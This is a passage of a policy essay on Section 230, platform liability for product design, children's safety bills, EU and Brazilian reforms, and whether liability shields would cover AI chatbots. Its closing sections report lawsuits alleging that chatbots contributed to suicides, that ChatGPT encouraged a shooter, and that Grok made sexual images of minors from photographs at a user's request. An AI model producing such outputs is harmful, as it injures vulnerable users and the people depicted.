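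Courts then narrowed FOSTA. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit ruled in a case against Reddit that victims must show the website itself violated the trafficking law, not just that its users did. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the new crime created by FOSTA but interpreted it as covering little more than aiding and abetting prostitution. These rulings limit the legal risk to lawful websites but leave victims with a difficult case to prove.

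Websites reacted before any court had interpreted the law. Craigslist closed its whole personals section within two days of the Senate vote, saying it could not risk its other services. Pounced.org, a small dating site for people who enjoy dressing as and drawing animal characters, also shut down. These closures show that the law scared some operators of lawful sites, but nobody has measured how many sites closed or never opened because of it.

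For *Erased* (2020), a report by the sex-worker group Hacking//Hustling, Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed 98 sex workers who used the internet and 38 who worked on the street. More than 70 per cent of the online group said FOSTA had made their income less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. Online advertising had let them screen clients before meeting. The sample was small and recruited through the group's own networks, so the percentages may not hold for sex workers generally. Backpage also closed the same week FOSTA became law, so respondents could hardly tell the two effects apart.

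Supporters of reform cite FOSTA because Congress amended Section 230 by an overwhelming vote and the internet kept working. Opponents cite the closed sites, the survey and the single prosecution as evidence that an exception can harm lawful users without achieving its purpose. Both sides use the facts fairly, but FOSTA provides little evidence about the effects of making platforms liable for harms they know about, because it attached heavy criminal penalties to a broad and unclear word, "facilitate".

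### Attempts to repeal the whole law

Reform proposals multiplied after 2018. In May 2020, two days after Twitter put a fact-checking label on his posts, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at Section 230. In September the Justice Department sent Congress a draft bill that would have removed the shield from websites that purposely facilitate crime or ignore unlawful material they know about, and allowed more suits over child abuse, terrorism and cyberstalking. It would also have limited protection for removing posts by replacing the phrase "otherwise objectionable" with a short list. The draft thus gave platforms reasons to remove more posts in some cases and fewer in others. Congress did not pass it. In December Trump vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it did not change Section 230, and both chambers overrode him.

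In May 2024 Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Frank Pallone, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, proposed a draft bill that would have ended Section 230 on 31 December 2025. This would have given Congress and the companies about 18 months to agree on something better. The committee held a hearing but the bill went no further, and Section 230 remained in force after that date.

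| Proposal | When Section 230 would end | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| McMorris Rodgers and Pallone draft (2024) | 31 December 2025 | House hearing, May 2024 |
| Hageman bill (December 2025) | 31 December 2026 | Referred to committee; no co-sponsors by April 2026 |
| Graham and Durbin bill (December 2025) | Two years after enactment | Referred to committee; no further action by June 2026 |
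| Blackburn's AI draft (March 2026) | Two years after enactment | Published for discussion, not formally introduced that month |

Graham and Durbin first planned to end Section 230 on 1 January 2027, according to The Decoder's *New bipartisan bill threatens to sunset key internet platform protection law*. The final version of their bill has ten sponsors, five from each party. Blumenthal described it as a way to force Big Tech "to the table".

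The threat is useful only if companies believe Congress would let the shield expire. If the shield expired, the old common law would return in up to fifty state versions, perhaps with the penalty for moderating content that *Stratton Oakmont* created. Many members fear that result, and companies know it, so companies may expect Congress to extend the shield instead, as it has repeatedly done with the cybersecurity law.

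Senators seemed sceptical of full repeal at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 18 March 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Lawmakers Appear Opposed to Full Section 230 Repeal* (2026). Riverfront Times' *Section 230 Reform Centers AI, Censorship, Children's Safety* reported that Cruz feared platforms would censor more to protect themselves from lawsuits. He preferred bills aimed at what he calls censorship by companies and government. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, a witness, Nadine Farid Johnson, suggested that protection should depend on meeting privacy and transparency standards.

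Blackburn, who had ended the AI moratorium, published her draft the same day. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) described a bill of nearly 300 pages that would replace some state AI laws with federal rules, require AI developers to take reasonable care, and repeal Section 230. Because the bill covered so much, several committees could claim a say over it.

### The fight over children's safety in 2026

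Congress has had more success adding duties for platforms than removing the shield. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 requires platforms, within 48 hours of a valid request, to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent. The children's safety bills of 2026 follow the same approach and have exposed disagreements that have little to do with Section 230's text.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act in March with only Republican votes. Its chairman, Brett Guthrie, then reached a compromise with Pallone that added privacy protections and let states pass stricter laws. On 29 June the House passed the bill by 267 votes to 117 under a fast procedure that requires two thirds of those voting, 11 votes more than the 256 it needed.

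The House bill would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" against a short list of harms, such as sexual exploitation, threats of violence, and drug sales. The Senate's KOSA would impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care that a product's design does not harm minors. Its longer list of harms includes eating disorders, depression, and compulsive use. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) reported that an industry source preferred the House standard as more familiar. Zach Lilly of the trade group NetChoice called the House bill an improvement but said it had the same constitutional flaw, treating lawful speech as harmful.

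Lawmakers also disagreed about how the House bill would affect lawsuits. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said it would let companies have cases like those they had just lost in New Mexico and California thrown out. Pallone replied that the bill set a minimum standard and that states could pass stronger laws, including a duty of care. They were partly talking about different things, because allowing states to pass new laws does not determine what happens to suits under existing ones.

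The Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA and three related bills on 5 August, according to *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026). The other three concerned pornography, chatbots and young people's privacy when using AI. McKinney (2026) had called them censorious and invasive of privacy in *Tomorrow's U.S. Senate Vote*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

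KOSA's sponsors then tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can prevent. Rand Paul objected on 30 September, and the Senate then left for the midterm elections. *Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt* (Ibrahim, 2026) supported his argument that the duty of care would lead platforms to suppress lawful speech. The bill had 76 co-sponsors, more than enough to overcome a filibuster, but Paul's objection meant that its supporters had to ask for several days of floor time, which Senate leaders had not given them. Graham had already proposed a "social media week" of votes for this reason.

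By mid-November advocates were again looking to the defence bill. Mollenkamp reported that a package of Senate amendments to it included a bill from Durbin and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, that would let victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that recklessly facilitated it. A right to sue may still achieve little if a company's terms of service send users to private arbitration, as Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, has argued its terms do. Hawley and Durbin introduced another bill to stop companies from doing this. Bills not enacted by 3 January 2027 will lapse with this Congress, and Durbin is retiring.

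### Do the parties disagree, or does the law work?

Some people attribute the lack of reform to partisan disagreement rather than lock-in. They point out that Republicans mostly complain that platforms remove too much, while Democrats mostly complain that they remove too little. Sponsors of the same repeal bill gave conflicting reasons. Blackburn said that platforms use Section 230 to silence conservatives, while Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, wanted to protect people from misinformation. If Cruz is right that platforms would censor more after repeal, the bill would work against Blackburn's purpose, and the First Amendment would still protect the removals.

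Disagreement between the parties fits the record of the general reforms well. When the parties agreed about a specific harm, as with sex trafficking, Congress acted about 15 months after the Senate's report on Backpage. Party disagreement fits the children's bills less well, because Republicans and Democrats sponsored both the House and Senate versions and the main division was between the two chambers. For those bills, the number of places where a bill can be stopped mattered more, along with doubt about whether a duty of care is constitutional.

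Defenders of Section 230 say Congress has left it alone because it works. On the day of the March hearing, the libertarian Cato Institute argued in *Cato Expert Available* (2026) that the law lets platforms moderate without becoming liable for everything their users say. Many senators who dislike large platforms share that view of the core rule and so resist repeal. But hardly any of them defended the law exactly as courts apply it, so satisfaction with the law explains why the basic idea has survived better than it explains why every detail has, such as protection for a host that knows a post is false.

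Lock-in is most convincing as an explanation for why Congress has not restored distributor liability. In 1998, a few months after *Zeran*, Congress could have restored it with one sentence, and few companies would have had to change how they worked. The idea was familiar because Congress was then writing a notice system for copyright. The same sentence today would affect services with billions of users, contradict decades of appellate decisions and draw opposition from both the technology lobby and free-speech groups. The change would probably get more votes now than in 1998, because the harms are better known, but Congress would also have to persuade far more people who have something to lose.

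## How courts and other countries narrowed the protection

The United States, the European Union and Brazil all narrowed their protections without repealing them. While Congress was deadlocked, American courts began to allow lawsuits that Section 230 had seemed to bar. The EU passed a new law, and a court ruling cut back Brazil's protections.

The American change relies on a distinction between what users post and what a company builds. People who sue a platform over someone else's post still usually lose, so plaintiffs began to sue platforms as makers of defective products, under the same state law that covers a car with bad brakes.

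### A filter that showed how fast you were driving

In May 2017 a car left a road in Wisconsin and hit a tree at about 113 miles an hour, killing the three young men inside. Shortly before, one of them had opened the messaging app Snapchat to record their speed with a filter that displayed it over a photo or video. Snapchat also gave users trophies without explaining how to earn them, and many young people believed the app rewarded speeds above 100 miles an hour. Parents sued Snap, the app's owner, for negligent design. A federal judge in California dismissed the case under Section 230.

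The Ninth Circuit revived the parents' lawsuit in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Under the usual three-part test, Snap was plainly an interactive computer service, but the claim did not treat it as a publisher. The parents said Snap had broken a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product, and Snap could have met that duty without changing or removing anything its users posted. The claim also did not depend on information from someone else, because Snap had made the filter and the trophies. But the judges said the parents could not blame Snap for showing the men other people's speeding videos. Snap removed the filter about six weeks after the ruling.

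Most features of a social network are harder to separate from users' posts. In 2025 the same court rejected a design claim against Grindr by a boy whose abusers had found him on the app when he was 15, because the features he criticised were part of how Grindr connected users. Judges therefore ask what the company would have to change. A company can delete a speed filter without touching users' posts, but it cannot screen out hateful posts without doing so. Endless scroll, which keeps loading posts as long as a person keeps scrolling, falls in between. A company could add a stopping point without deleting any posts, but each user would then see fewer of them.

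### The question the Supreme Court left open

Software that recommends posts raises the same difficulty. Nohemi Gonzalez, a California student, was one of 130 people killed in the Islamic State attacks in Paris in November 2015. According to Fortune (2022), her relatives sued Google because YouTube had hosted hundreds of the group's videos and its algorithms had recommended them to the viewers most likely to be interested. A judge dismissed the suit and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court then took the case to consider how far Section 230 reaches.

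In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the Supreme Court left open whether Section 230 protects a platform's algorithmic recommendations. It ruled in a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in May 2023 that a platform does not aid a terrorist attack merely by hosting militants' posts and letting its ordinary algorithms recommend them. The Gonzalez family's claims were nearly identical and would probably fail with or without Section 230, so the Court sent their case back without interpreting the statute.

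In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled that Section 230 did not protect TikTok from liability for its own recommendations. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old from Pennsylvania, died after copying a "blackout challenge" video, in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok's main feed had recommended such a video to her. The court applied *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court ruling on platforms' own expression from two months earlier. It reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own speech, and that Section 230 protects a company only from liability for other people's speech. The judges left open whether the result would be the same if a child had searched for the video herself.

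The reasoning is open to a serious objection. A newspaper expresses itself when it chooses which readers' letters to print, but choosing them is also what a publisher does, and Section 230 forbids treating a platform as the publisher of other people's words. If every choice of posts became the platform's own speech, Section 230 would protect very little. The ruling may also help plaintiffs less than it seems to, because a company that loses Section 230 protection on this ground can argue that the First Amendment protects the same recommendations.

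### The Los Angeles verdict

The first jury trial in a large group of lawsuits over social media and young people began in Los Angeles in early 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine and had become addicted to both. She accused the companies of negligently designing features that kept children using the apps, and of failing to warn about them. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial began.

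Because of Section 230, Judge Carolyn Kuhl told jurors not to hold the companies liable for the content of the posts the woman had seen, but she let them consider how the companies had designed their apps. In March the jury found Meta and Google negligent. It awarded $3 million in compensation (Axios, *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits*, 2026) and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the total was $4.2 million.

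A jury cannot easily follow that instruction, because endless scroll is compelling only if the next post might be interesting. Meta made this its main argument for throwing out the verdict. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported that the judge refused on 9 June, and Meta appealed the following month. A New York appeals court had accepted a similar argument in 2025, in a suit over the racist mass shooting at a Buffalo supermarket. It held that the allegedly addictive features were inseparable from the posts that influenced the gunman.

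### The New Mexico verdict

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in December 2023, after state investigators posed as children on its apps. The state accused Meta of misleading the public about safety in its own statements and of creating a public nuisance. In 2024, Judge Bryan Biedscheid refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

In the first phase of the trial, in March 2026, the jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms, and it imposed $375 million in civil penalties. In the second phase, Biedscheid decided the public nuisance claim himself. Public nuisance is an old doctrine against conduct that harms a whole community, such as pollution. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reported that he compared the platforms to factories and psychological harm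 to their pollution. On 6 August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million.

He also ordered Meta to change how the apps work for children in New Mexico, including a 90-hour monthly limit for users under 18, warnings, hidden "like" counts and restrictions on AI chatbots. Meta must ask users it believes are under 13 for proof of age, although federal privacy law restricts the data it can collect from them for that purpose. The order set no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal.

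Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, endless scroll or algorithmic recommendations, though these were the features that critics most often called addictive. He reasoned that Meta's competitors use them too, so restricting only Meta would harm it. This is an example of lock-in, because the whole industry had adopted a practice and that made it harder for a court to forbid one company to use it.

The $942 million total was also small for Meta, equal to less than six days of profit. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) put the company's 2025 profit at about $60 billion. Investors seemed unconcerned.

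Calvert (2026), in *Lessons from New Mexico*, objected that states should not use nuisance law to fund large remedial programmes or to have judges redesign services that carry speech. He has a point about the "like" counts. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit struck down a California rule that hid them from minors unless a parent agreed, because the rule regulated speech according to its content. New Mexico is outside the Ninth Circuit, so Biedscheid did not have to follow that ruling, but Meta can use it on appeal. A penalty for deceiving the public is much easier to defend. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reported that in October another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for lying about its data privacy practices, a case that also concerned the company's own statements.

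### The federal cases and a smaller right of appeal

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers is hearing about 2,400 related suits in federal court in California and has decided feature by feature which claims can proceed. In early 2026, in a case brought by the Breathitt County schools in Kentucky, she again held that certain design choices are independent enough of users' content to fall outside Section 230, according to Goldman's *Catching Up on Some Social Media Addiction Rulings*. She has allowed fewer claims than some state courts have, and did not allow those over endless scroll in the states' case against Meta.

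Meta and TikTok asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn her rulings before any trial. On 10 August 2026 the court refused to hear the appeals. It held, in an opinion available on FindLaw, that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued, so a company that loses an early motion must wait for a final judgment to appeal. The judges therefore did not decide whether Section 230 covers the design claims. They also declined to postpone the states' trial, which was due to begin two days later, according to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026).

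After this ruling, judges can still dismiss weak cases at the outset, but a company wrongly denied Section 230 protection has to pay for discovery and perhaps a trial before an appeals court can correct the mistake. Meta can afford that much more easily than a start-up can. EFF, the digital rights group, complained that the panel had failed to discuss a 2008 decision by a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges, which said Section 230 must protect websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". The 2008 passage did not concern the timing of appeals, the issue in 2026, but EFF is right that the ruling removes some of the shield's value.

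The states' trial did not produce an appeal either. Gonzalez Rogers had planned to use an advisory jury, whose verdict would not have bound her, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. Meta settled first. The $17 billion is a maximum, and a separate agreement with Texas could bring Meta's total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Because Meta agreed to the terms, the settlement can include limits on "like" counts that a court might strike down if a legislature imposed them. The settlement also leaves the meaning of Section 230 unchanged.

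### Will the Supreme Court decide?

The Supreme Court has turned down several Section 230 cases since *Gonzalez*. In 2024 it refused to hear a suit against Snap by a student whose teacher had used the app to groom him. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch dissented, and Thomas objected that platforms call posts their own speech to get First Amendment protection but other people's speech when sued. In 2025 the Court refused to hear a suit against Meta over a church shooting (Stohr, *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting*). In May 2026 it also let Vermont's suit over Instagram proceed, but Meta's appeal concerned whether Vermont courts had jurisdiction.

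In August 2026 Meta filed two petitions that do raise the issue. One challenges an April ruling by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, which allowed the state to sue over Instagram's design because the alleged harm did not come from the posts themselves. The other challenges a Nevada decision that relied on similar reasoning in an earlier TikTok case. By early December the justices had not announced that they would hear either.

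The Nevada court held that Section 230 does not protect endless scroll, autoplay and notifications because they are Meta's own choices, and that the First Amendment does not protect them because they are not expressive enough. Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that deciding how much to show, for how long and to whom is ordinary editing, as when a newspaper lays out its front page, and says of the two holdings that "both cannot be right". Both can be right if a feature is neither somebody else's information nor a form of expression. A speed filter is a plausible example, but "like" counts are a poor one because they report what other users did.

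Meta also claims that courts have split eight to four in its favour. This count exaggerates the disagreement. It places the Ninth Circuit on Meta's side without citing *Lemmon*. Several of the eight rulings concerned harm that resulted from the posts or messages of militants, drug dealers or sexual predators, and the Massachusetts test would probably bar many of those claims too. Meta counts the Fourth Circuit among the four, but that court applied Section 230 in the church shooting case, where the plaintiff blamed Facebook's algorithm for radicalising the killer. Courts do disagree about features such as endless scroll, however, so a company can face liability in Boston for a design that Section 230 protects in Manhattan.

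Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against TikTok Can Proceed in Nevada*, objects more broadly, asking which online publishers do not depend on capturing attention. No court has yet drawn a firm line between a service that people like using and one that is defective because they cannot stop using it.

### Europe kept the exemption and added duties

The European Union's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 gave hosts a protection closer to the American copyright safe harbour than to Section 230. A host was not liable for a user's illegal material if it did not know about the material and removed it promptly after learning of it. The rule covered every kind of illegality, including libel, so Europe used roughly the system of liability after notice that *Zeran* had rejected. The directive also barred governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything their users posted.

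The EU's E-Commerce Directive did not say what a notice of illegal content should contain or give users a right to an explanation when a host removed their posts. Member states filled some of these gaps. Germany passed a law in 2017 that required large social networks to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. In 2019 the EU made large video and music sharing sites directly liable for copyright infringement in their users' uploads unless they met a set of conditions.

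The Digital Services Act of 2022 kept the hosting exemption almost word for word, along with the ban on general monitoring. It added that a host does not lose its protection merely by voluntarily looking for illegal material, which deals with the problem that *Stratton Oakmont* had created in New York. It also imposed new duties that depend on a service's type and size.

| Service | Main duties added |
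|---|---|
| All hosts | A system for reporting illegal material; reasons to users for removals |
| Online platforms, except small firms | Appeals against removals; priority for expert complainants; no manipulative design; protection of minors, with no advertising based on profiling them |
| Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Yearly assessment and reduction of risks, including risks to minors and mental health; outside audits; a feed not based on profiling; an advertising archive; data for researchers |

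A platform that breaks one of these duties keeps its hosting exemption but faces a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, and users can claim compensation for losses the breach caused. This avoids the disputes over lost protection that arise under section 512 in the United States. The duties to audit risks and give data to researchers also address the secrecy that early dismissal of lawsuits creates there, without an injured person having to sue first.

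Enforcement has been slow. The largest services had to comply from August 2023, and the rest from February 2024. The European Commission opened its first formal case, against X (formerly Twitter), in December 2023. Two years later it imposed its first fine, €120 million, on X for a misleading blue check mark, an inadequate advertising archive and obstructing researchers, but not for any illegal post. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, called the fine an attack on American technology companies.

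The Commission has obtained some results faster by negotiating. TikTok withdrew a feature that paid users to watch videos in August 2024, less than four months after the Commission opened a case about its addictive effect. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that endless scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on TikTok broke the law. The New Mexico judge declined to restrict nearly the same features. A regulator with authority over the whole market can open cases against rivals too, so it has less reason to worry about singling out one company.

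### Brazil's court sorted harms by type

Brazil's internet law, the Marco Civil da Internet of April 2014, protected platforms more strongly than the European directive. Under Article 19, a platform was liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove that specific post. The aim was to prevent private censorship, because a company that could wait for a judge had no reason to delete a post merely because someone complained. The law made an exception for intimate images published without consent, which a platform had to remove when the victim asked.

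Under Article 19 of Brazil's internet law, someone complaining about a fake profile or a threatening post had to go to court before the platform risked liability. The Senate passed a bill to impose wider duties in 2020, but it stalled in the lower house in 2023 after technology companies heavily opposed it. On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court, Brazil's highest, voted 8 to 3 to hold Article 19 partly unconstitutional because it did not sufficiently protect fundamental rights and democracy. The court's rule applies to future cases until Congress passes a new law.

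The ruling replaced the single requirement of a court order with several rules:

- For most crimes and other unlawful acts, and for fake accounts, a platform can be liable if it ignores a private notice.
- For libel and other offences against a person's honour, a victim still needs a court order, but once a judge has ruled a post unlawful, platforms must remove copies after a simple notice.
- For paid advertisements, boosted posts and material spread by networks of bots, the law presumes the platform liable even without a notice, unless it proves that it acted diligently and in reasonable time.
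- For the gravest material, such as child sexual abuse, terrorism, incitement to suicide and attacks on democracy, a platform must prevent mass circulation. It is liable for a systemic failure, not for one post that it missed.

Email and private messaging services keep the old protection for private communications. Platforms must also publish yearly reports and have a legal representative in Brazil.

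In libel cases, the Brazilian justices accepted the concern about false complaints that had decided *Zeran*, but they rejected it for advertisements that platforms had been paid to show. The weakness of the first rule is that "unlawful" covers a great deal, so platforms may remove doubtful posts to be safe. Three dissenting justices thought the existing law was constitutional, and critics of the majority said the Court had written legislation that Congress had declined to pass.

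### How long correction took

| Protection | Enacted | Correction | Years | Limits of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230, sex trafficking | 1996 | Act of Congress, 2018 | 22 | Courts interpreted it narrowly |
| Section 230, product design | 1996 | *Lemmon*, 2021; first jury verdicts, 2026 | 25 to 30 | Courts disagree; Meta is contesting the verdicts |
| Section 230, recommendations | 1996 | *Anderson*, 2024 | 28 | Binds federal courts in three states |
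| EU hosting exemption | 2000 | Digital Services Act, 2022; fully applied 2024 | 22 to 24 | Exemption remains; first fine in 2025 |
| Brazil's court-order rule | 2014 | Supreme Federal Court, 2025 | 11 | Libel and private messages keep the old rule |

Counting from Section 230's enactment in 1996 overstates the delay for some harms. Nobody could have written a rule about endless scroll then, and Instagram did not exist until 2010. But people could recognise sex trafficking and impersonation as soon as they happened, and Section 230 still blocked the victims' claims.

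Supporters of early protection can fairly argue that these corrections were better informed than any rule from the 1990s would have been. The EU could reserve its heaviest duties for services with at least 45 million users because it knew by 2022 which services were largest, and the Brazilian justices could single out boosted posts because platforms had been selling them for years. Neither change has destroyed the internet industry, but both are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on new firms.

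The argument against waiting is that each correction came after the companies had grown large and people were using the features every day. Snap could delete its speed filter in weeks because little depended on it. Endless scroll helps Meta, TikTok and YouTube earn money, and American courts still disagree on whether anyone may sue over it, even after two verdicts and a settlement of up to $17 billion. The people whose cases forced the changes had already been hurt, and those who sued too early, such as Matthew Herrick, got nothing.

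Brazil's Congress had stalled too, so the country's quicker correction does not show that its shield was easier to remove politically. Brazil's highest court could use the constitution against the shield, while the American constitution protects much of what platforms do. American judges have had to narrow their shield one case at a time, and they cannot exempt small firms as the EU did. Most of the claims they allowed, including those in *Lemmon*, *Anderson*, Los Angeles and New Mexico, relied on state law.

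## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The 2025 moratorium would have restricted state law, which was the basis for most of the suits that narrowed Section 230. Section 230's history is a direct warning about AI only if the moratorium would also have stopped people from suing, and lawyers disagreed about whether it would.

### Would people still have been able to sue?

The House committee's text barred states from enforcing laws "regulating" AI unless the laws met certain conditions. One condition was that the law put no substantive requirement on AI, and the drafters counted "civil liability" as such a requirement. They exempted a "generally applicable law" only if its requirement "is imposed in the same manner on models and systems" other than AI ones "that provide comparable functions".

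The Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats argued in *Ten Years of Total Immunity* that this exception would never apply. They said AI mostly replaces people, so there is often no comparable system to treat the same way. If hospital software misreads a scan, for example, the comparison is with a radiologist, who is not a model or a system. The bill also defined AI so broadly that it covered almost all similar software. The Democrats added that the Supreme Court counts damages suits as a form of regulation. On their reading, the moratorium would have blocked state suits for negligence, fraud and wrongful death whenever AI was involved, and victims would have lost access to company records through discovery.

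Frazier and Thierer read the same exception as protecting those suits. They listed product defect law, consumer protection law, civil rights law and "court-based common law remedies" among the protections that would continue, because these laws apply to everyone.

The Democrats' view is weakened by the fact that judges usually avoid readings that give an exception no effect. Some of their examples were also weak. They claimed that an automated car could drive through a school zone at 90 miles an hour without breaking any enforceable law, but speed limits already apply in the same way to cars without AI, including an old car on cruise control. Their argument about chatbots was stronger. A judge would have to decide whether the nearest comparable system is a search engine, a recorded helpline or nothing at all, and a company could raise that question at the start of every case.

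A legislature could easily have misjudged which laws the moratorium covered. Frazier and Thierer, for example, suggested that a state worried about biased lending should avoid a law on AI discrimination and instead strengthen its general rules for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending". But the moratorium covered automated decision systems as well as AI, so the law they recommended would probably have been unenforceable too.

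Ted Cruz's Senate version said generally applicable laws could include common law, which answered part of the Democrats' objection. If Frazier and Thierer were right, the moratorium resembled the internet tax ban, which restricted governments and left private lawsuits alone. But if the Democrats were right, it would have been a broader shield than Section 230, which still lets a person defamed on a forum sue the author of the post.

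### A chatbot writes its own answers

Section 230 protects a company from liability for information that someone else provided. A chatbot composes its own answers, so most lawyers doubt that the law covers them. According to Reason, the chatbot is the speaker, and Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, agrees. GZERO Media reported that Justice Gorsuch suggested something similar when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023. In the lawsuit over the 14-year-old Florida boy, Character.AI did not rely on Section 230, and an expert told Fortune (2025) that this was a kind of recognition that the defence was probably not valid for chatbots.

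The argument for shielding AI tools from liability is more persuasive when a tool mainly organises other people's words, as when it summarises a shop's customer reviews. For chatbots in general, the argument is that they build their answers from a user's question and from text that other people wrote. But human authors also learn from what they read, and they are still responsible for what they write.

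Courts have begun to distinguish between using AI to moderate posts and using it to alter advertisements. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's guide for platforms, describes three rulings from the federal trial court in northern California. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the court held that a platform keeps its Section 230 protection when it uses AI to moderate posts. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), which concerned tools that enhance or revise advertisements, it held that a platform might lose protection by contributing too much to an advertisement. Whether Meta had done so was a question of fact, which usually requires discovery. According to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), recent cases suggest that judges are becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 at the start of a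 case.

No appeals court has settled whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own output. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2023 would have removed the doubt by excluding generative AI from the law. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, thought a suit that three Tennessee teenagers brought against xAI could test the boundaries of Section 230. The teenagers allege that xAI's chatbot, Grok, turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material at a user's request.

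### The suits against chatbot makers

In the first prominent case, in Florida, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed, including wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that the alleged defect lay in its design and not in the ideas it expressed, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. The company also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but Futurism reported that Conway said it had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". The parties settled before she reached the merits, according to Mondaq, so the ruling shows only that such a claim can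 survive an early motion.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that the company blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's answer that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. This is an ordinary defence about what caused the death, and a jury can weigh it.

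The number of lawsuits has grown quickly. Psychiatric Times (2026) counted at least 10 suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies by the end of 2025, involving seven suicides. In June 2026, a California court consolidated 12 cases against OpenAI. The lawyers' motion described eight of them, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By late July, there were about two dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

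| Case | Harm alleged | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Settled after most claims survived an early motion |
| *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (California state court) | Suicides and other self-harm | Judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026 |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* (federal court) | Suicide of a man who had killed his mother | Judge refused in April 2026 to halt it in favour of the state cases |
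| Suit over the 2025 Florida State University shooting | ChatGPT encouraged the gunman | OpenAI asked for dismissal in September 2026 |
| Tennessee teenagers' suit against xAI | Sexual images made from their photographs | Filed by March 2026 |
| Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies | Unfair or deceptive practices | Filed in early 2026 |

MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) and Daily Journal (2026) reported on the progress of the two groups of OpenAI cases. In October, the families' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old, and said they expected these to join the California group.

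These plaintiffs still face the difficulties that defeated some claims against Grindr and Backpage. In the Florida State case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. But Conway ruled on Garcia's claims seven months after she filed them, and no broad immunity blocked them. Chatbot makers began without the protection that internet companies had for most of their history, so a new federal shield for AI would be a larger change than an extension of Section 230.

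### The industry is no longer small

Congress wrote the 1990s laws for a small industry. Even Prodigy had only about two million subscribers, and most American households were not yet online when Congress passed the tax ban. A few of the online companies had rich owners, but nobody could be sure the business would last.

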